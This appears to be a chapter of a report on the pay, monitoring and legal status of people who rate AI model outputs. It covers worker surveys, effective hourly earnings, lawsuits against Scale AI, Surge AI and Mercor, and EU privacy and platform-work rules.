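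### Who the surveys reach

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report from the Communications Workers of America, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 in-depth interviews. The union's branch for workers at Google's parent company and its contractors conducted the research with the advocacy group TechEquity. Respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 over a full year. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, and only 23% had health insurance through their employer.

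*Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) reports a survey of Mechanical Turk workers. The researchers received 207 responses and dropped 59 as spam or incomplete. They set a lower minimum approval rate than most requesters did, to hear from workers who were usually screened out. The lowest hourly pay respondents said they would accept averaged $13.72, with a median of $12.

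Earlier studies put median earnings on the site between $1.77 and $2.54 an hour, so few workers could have kept to such a minimum all day. Some may have compared the listed payment with the time a task should take, without counting the time they spent looking for it. The survey paid about $15 an hour, which may also have attracted people who were choosy about pay.

In the union's survey, 86% of respondents worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. The share among all raters may be lower, because a union tends to hear from people it already knows or who want something to change. A survey posted on a platform tends to understate workers' problems, because people who have lost their accounts can't answer it. Platforms quote satisfied raters in their advertising, and journalists often find raters through a dispute or a leak.

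Accounts from other countries include some of the same complaints. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* follows John, from Brighton in England, who found Outlier in December 2024 while looking for extra money before starting a PhD in literature. It also reports accusations of underpayment and wage theft against the outsourcing companies that manage this work.

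Pay can be far lower outside rich countries. The Guardian reported in 2023 that workers in Nairobi, employed by the outsourcing company Sama, had reviewed graphic and violent material for ChatGPT for less than $2 an hour. The US workers' median of $15 an hour is more than seven times that. The union argues in its report that US data workers face conditions similar to those in poorer countries, which may be true of waiting and poor training but not of pay.

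### From the advertised rate to real earnings

Suppose a platform offers a rater $40 an hour. The rater spends five unpaid hours on assessments and then gets 20 hours of paid work, so the $800 covers 25 hours and comes to $32 an hour. Other losses reduce it further:

| What happens, added one at a time | Total pay | Hours spent | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours of work at the advertised rate | $800 | 20 | $40.00 |
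| Five unpaid hours of assessment | $800 | 25 | $32.00 |
| Four unpaid hours waiting for tasks | $800 | 29 | $27.59 |
| Two hours of work rejected without pay, one in each half of the project | $720 | 29 | $24.83 |
| The rate falls to $30 halfway through | $630 | 29 | $21.72 |

The rater ends up with a little over half the advertised rate, although nobody has broken the promise to pay $40 at the start.

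An unpaid assessment lowers a rater's hourly pay less when the project lasts longer. If the project ran for 200 hours instead of 20, five unpaid hours would reduce the rate only from $40 to about $39. With the same assessment, a project that pays $60 an hour but ends after ten hours would pay $40 an hour overall. To choose between the two offers, a rater would need to know how long each project will last, but platforms often can't or don't promise a length.

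Applicants who fail also spend time on the tests. Suppose each applicant spends five unpaid hours on tests, one in four passes, and that person then works for 20 hours. Averaged over the group's 40 paid and unpaid hours, the pay is $20 an hour, and three of the four get none of it. Five hours is long for a single platform's general test, but someone who applies to several platforms or has to qualify for several projects could easily spend that much time. Mercor reduces the unpaid time by paying for its trial work.

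In the Communications Workers of America survey, 66% of respondents reported spending at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% reported more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone working the median 29 hours a week at the median wage of $15 an hour would earn $435. Three additional hours of unpaid waiting would reduce their effective wage to $13.59 an hour, and eight would reduce it to $11.76.

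Rejection and rate cuts are harder to quantify. Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* describes clients who lost all their pay for a task when they missed a time limit they considered unrealistic. The firm represents raters who are suing Scale AI and Surge AI, so this is one side's account. If it is accurate, a rater who takes 61 minutes on a task with a one-hour limit earns nothing, but may be paid in full for submitting a hurried answer after 59 minutes.

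A project can also end without warning. Katya, a Mercor contractor, was saving her earnings from her first project for the first and last months' rent on a flat. A few days after the project paused, a supervisor told the group it was over, according to 科技迷M. As far as the account shows, Katya had done nothing wrong and received the pay she had earned. But she could no longer count on the income.

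### Scores and decisions that raters can't check

Respondents to the Mechanical Turk survey were frustrated when requesters rejected their work without explanation, especially when the rejection was automatic. They avoided requesters who rejected a lot of work or communicated badly. Some considered a 99% approval rate unreasonably hard to reach, because even careful workers could have work rejected for no reason they could identify.

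Kauffman, who became an organiser with the workers' group Turkopticon in 2020, describes requesters who rejected large batches of finished work at once and faulty algorithms that suspended accounts. Mechanical Turk could also ban people who shared an internet address, including relatives in the same home. Shared homes could be an innocent explanation for some of the closely related addresses that Xu and Malkin found among suspected AI users on the site, though families seem unlikely to account for 41% of participants.

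Current platforms also make automated decisions. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a notice that Scale AI published for Outlier raters in August 2026. On some projects, Scale captures the rater's screen about once a minute. According to the notice, automatic detection can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, and in severe cases one screenshot may be enough. A rater who opens ChatGPT in another tab for personal use might have to explain a screenshot they have never seen.

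Workers often complain about appeals. Clients of Clarkson Law Firm allege that they could not challenge an automated system that controlled their work and income. In announcing the suit against Scale, the firm also alleges that people who complained about pay or conditions were more likely to lose their jobs. In a similar case, Appen, an older data company, dismissed raters and later reinstated them. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the dismissals part of a pattern of "very swift retaliation" against technology workers who organise.

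A platform can keep its detection methods secret and still tell a rater which task and rule are in question. If it said, "We think an AI model wrote the explanation in task 212," the rater could reply with their drafts.

### How this could affect the ratings

Unexplained rejections can make careful work seem pointless. Ho and colleagues suggested that fear of rejection makes workers more careful, but it can only do that if workers believe care helps. A rater who has had good work rejected several times may decide that requesters reject work at random, and see no reason to read an answer twice.

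Raters can learn what a customer wants from a rejection that includes a reason, but without one they mostly learn to avoid that customer. Respondents to the Mechanical Turk survey also wanted more examples and detailed instructions, and nearly half wanted to know more about how the customer would use their answers. When judging whether a customer was reasonable and reliable, they ranked clear instructions second, after pay.

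**Time limits** may do more direct harm. Some workers in the union's survey had an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of them felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. In the tenant example, a rater might need 15 minutes to find the local rule on nail holes. A rater who has only ten minutes would sensibly judge which answer sounds better, and raters who do this miss more errors in confident writing.

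Setting a minimum time for a task doesn't solve the problem. Mechanical Turk workers reported that when a requester did this, they often finished early and did something else until the time was up. The requester would then see a long completion time and might mistake it for a sign of careful work.

**Missing training** could be more serious for expert work. In the union's survey, 87% of respondents said they were regularly given tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Respondents judged for themselves what was adequate, and they did several kinds of data work, so the figure doesn't mean that 87% of chatbot ratings come from unqualified people. Laboratories still have reason to ask what platforms do when a rater can't judge a task. Google's raters could at least add a note saying so.

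Nearly half of the Mechanical Turk respondents admitted giving **false personal details**, such as their age, gender or education, often because they were worried about privacy. This matters when a laboratory selects raters to represent a particular group. If it wants the views of women over 60, for example, and some of the raters are actually men of 30, the ratings won't accurately reflect those women's views. The false details do little harm if the laboratory only wants to know whether an answer follows the guidelines.

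These effects are plausible, but the surveys did not measure whether the ratings were actually worse. The earlier experiment on requesters' reputations suggests they might not be, since requesters with bad reputations waited longer but received work that was just as good. A laboratory that treats raters badly may therefore have more trouble finding people than getting good work from those who accept. It is unclear whether this also holds for expert tasks that take several hours, where a rater has many more opportunities to cut corners.

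### Why people choose the work

Some raters like the work very much. Katya, a former freelance journalist, had moved into content marketing and then watched AI automate much of that field. She hated the idea of training a model to do her old job, but she enjoyed the work and thought the pay was good. She said it felt like having a real job.

Raters can also work from home and choose their own hours. Kauffman says Mechanical Turk attracted carers, single parents and people with disabilities. Kauffman values this flexibility but does not regard the low pay as a free choice, because people who can't commute have fewer alternatives. Some respondents to the 2023 survey said they earned more on Mechanical Turk than they could elsewhere, which surprised the researchers.

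The highest rates are far above the union survey's median. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) describes platforms recruiting specialists for $100 an hour or more, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 and above. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week. At $400 an hour, a lawyer who spent five unpaid hours on assessments and then worked 20 paid hours would still average $320 an hour.

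Higher pay does not make the work more secure, and Bianet's article describes even highly qualified raters as expendable. Losing a project may leave someone in Katya's position unable to rent a flat, while a radiologist with a hospital salary may hardly notice the loss.

More pay doesn't always produce more careful work. One Mechanical Turk respondent said that "extremely high pay rates cause rushing", because workers try to complete as many tasks as possible before others take them. This is a problem with first-come, first-served tasks more than with high pay. A platform could avoid it by reserving a fixed number of tasks for each rater.

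### What it means to be a contractor

Most platforms treat raters as independent contractors, who are legally in business for themselves. California law gives employees, but not contractors, the right to a minimum wage, overtime, meal and rest breaks, on-time pay and reimbursement of business expenses. Treating an employee as a contractor is called misclassification.

Contractors also pay more Social Security and Medicare tax than employees. On the $630 from the earlier example, a self-employed American would owe about $89. An employee would pay about $48, and the employer would pay the same amount. The difference of about $41, before deductions, reduces the example's hourly earnings from $21.72 to about $20.30.

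California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can prove all three parts of what lawyers call the ABC test:

| The company must prove that the worker | How this might apply to a rater |
|---|---|
| Is free from its control, in the contract and in practice | Screen monitoring and strict time limits suggest control, while free choice of hours suggests independence |
| Does work outside its usual business | This is hard for a company that sells ratings and training data |
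| Has an established independent business doing the same kind of work | A freelance editor might qualify, but someone who rates for one platform probably would not |

If a company fails any one part, the worker is an employee. The second part looks especially hard for Scale and Surge to meet, since they sell rated and written answers. A platform that only connects customers with raters could argue that its business is running a marketplace, though a court might look at how much it controls.

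Raters could lose some flexibility if they became employees. A company that had to pay raters while they waited for work might hire fewer of them and ask them to work set shifts. California law does not require set shifts, and employees can have flexible hours, but the risk matters to someone who rates answers between hospital appointments.

### The cases against Scale, Surge and Mercor

Steve McKinney, a former Scale contributor, sued the company in San Francisco in December 2024. The defendants also included the staffing firm HireArt and Scale's chief executive at the time, Alexandr Wang. According to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, McKinney alleged that Scale took periodic screenshots, cut pay when tasks ran over its time estimates and moved people to lower-paying projects without notice.

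Scale denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million, and the court has preliminarily approved the settlement. It covers people who worked for Scale or two related companies while living in California between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026. If 10,000 people shared the money equally, each would get $1,250 before legal fees. King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers in similar cases, sees the payment as a sign that Scale would have struggled to pass the ABC test. That is reasonable, but companies also settle cases they expect to win, to avoid the expense and risk of a trial.

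The settlement leaves open whether Scale misclassified its raters. No court has found that it did, and the settlement sets no precedent for Surge or Mercor.

In another case against Scale, Chloe Agape, a former worker in New York, accused it and HireArt of wage theft on May 9, 2025. Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* reports that the US Department of Labor dropped its own investigation of Scale the same day. That decision does not establish that Scale followed the law.

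In a separate suit over disturbing content, Outlier raters say their work caused nightmares, depression and post-traumatic stress. *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit* reports their claim that the companies offered access to a therapist but ignored people who asked for help. The suit is more about psychological harm than hourly pay, but it raises the same problem of workers fearing retaliation if they complain.

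| Company | Who sued and when | Main allegation | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Steve McKinney, December 2024 | Misclassification and unpaid wages | $12.5 million settlement with preliminary approval; Scale denies liability |
| Scale AI | Chloe Agape, May 2025 | Wage theft | No ruling reported |
| Surge AI | A rater, for a proposed class, May 2025 | Misclassification and unpaid wages | No ruling reported |
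| Mercor | A worker named White, May 2026 | Misclassification of more than 30,000 people | Mercor asked for arbitration in June; no ruling reported |

The suit against Surge rests on much the same argument as McKinney's. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) quotes the claim that Surge got a "major windfall in labor costs" by treating raters as contractors. Clarkson filed both suits in the same San Francisco court, so the judges will apply the same test if Surge's case goes to trial.

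The case against Mercor is in a federal court in Texas. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) reports White's allegation that Mercor called people contractors to avoid payroll taxes and benefits. Mercor itself has reported about 30,000 contractors, but the dispute is over whether they are really employees.

*AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026) reports that Mercor wants the judge to send White to arbitration, where a private decision-maker hears the dispute instead of a court. If White had to arbitrate individually, as companies often require, he would be arguing one claim instead of 30,000. Few raters would pursue a case alone over a few hundred dollars of unpaid time, so the judge's decision on arbitration could matter as much as employment law.

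Contractors have also filed at least seven class actions over Mercor's data breach, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. Those cases are about whether Mercor protected personal information, so winning them would not make the contractors employees.

### European complaints about monitoring

European raters have challenged Scale through privacy law. On October 27, 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, accusing Scale of breaking the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. noyb announced the complaints in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*.

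The complaints describe up to 19 trackers on Outlier, some of which allegedly recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research group in Paris, found that the records could be turned into a video of a whole work session, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026). noyb also wants regulators to examine how Outlier assigns tasks. Four raters asked for their personal data, but noyb says they got no answer. That data could show raters why their work had stopped.

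Scale rejected the accusations the next day. It said that monitoring prevents fraud, protects customers' secrets and ensures correct pay, and that raters themselves switch on the screen recording. But Popular AI points out that Scale's own notice gives the company's "legitimate interests", not raters' consent, as the legal basis for screen monitoring. Regulators must weigh those interests against the rights of the people Scale monitors. Raters can refuse monitoring, but then can't do paid work on projects that require it.

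No regulator has found that Scale broke the law. Even if one does, a fine could be hard to collect because Scale has no base in the EU (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*).

### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The EU also has a law for people who work through platforms, the Platform Work Directive of 2024. *Data Laws at Work* (2025) lists it with the GDPR and the AI Act as the laws that have made the EU a leader in workers' digital rights. EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law. It covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides, and applies to work done in the EU even if the platform is based outside the EU.

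The directive makes it easier for raters to prove they are employees. If the facts show that a platform controls and directs someone's work, the law presumes that person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Each country applies its own definition of employment, so raters in Paris and Vienna could get different results.

Its rules on automated decisions protect contractors as well as employees:

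| Decision about a rater | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| Assigning tasks or setting pay automatically | Explain the main factors and how much each one counts |
| Refusing pay with the help of an automated system | Give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect |
| Restricting, suspending or closing an account | Have a person make the decision, and give written reasons if an automated system supported it |
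| Answering a request to review such a decision | Reply in writing within two weeks, and correct the decision or pay compensation if it broke the rater's rights |

Platforms also may not collect data about private conversations, or about people when they are not working or offering to work. They may not identify a rater by searching a database of faces, but comparing a selfie with the rater's own passport can still be legal.

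These rules could require changes at Outlier. Under the directive, software may flag a suspicious screen image, but a person has to decide whether to suspend the rater. For this review to protect raters, that person would need enough time and authority to disagree with the software. A screenshot taken once a minute could also capture a private message, which Outlier would have trouble justifying.

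The duty to give reasons would also conflict with the rule on OpenAI's projects that reviewers must not explain their suspicions to raters. If a platform used automatic flags to suspend a rater in the EU, it would have to give a reason the rater could respond to. The duty might not cover a suspension based only on a human reviewer's suspicion.

Raters' protection still depends on their country's law. If a country missed the December deadline, raters there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Raters outside the EU get no new rights from it, although a platform might find it simpler to give everyone the same written reasons and appeals.
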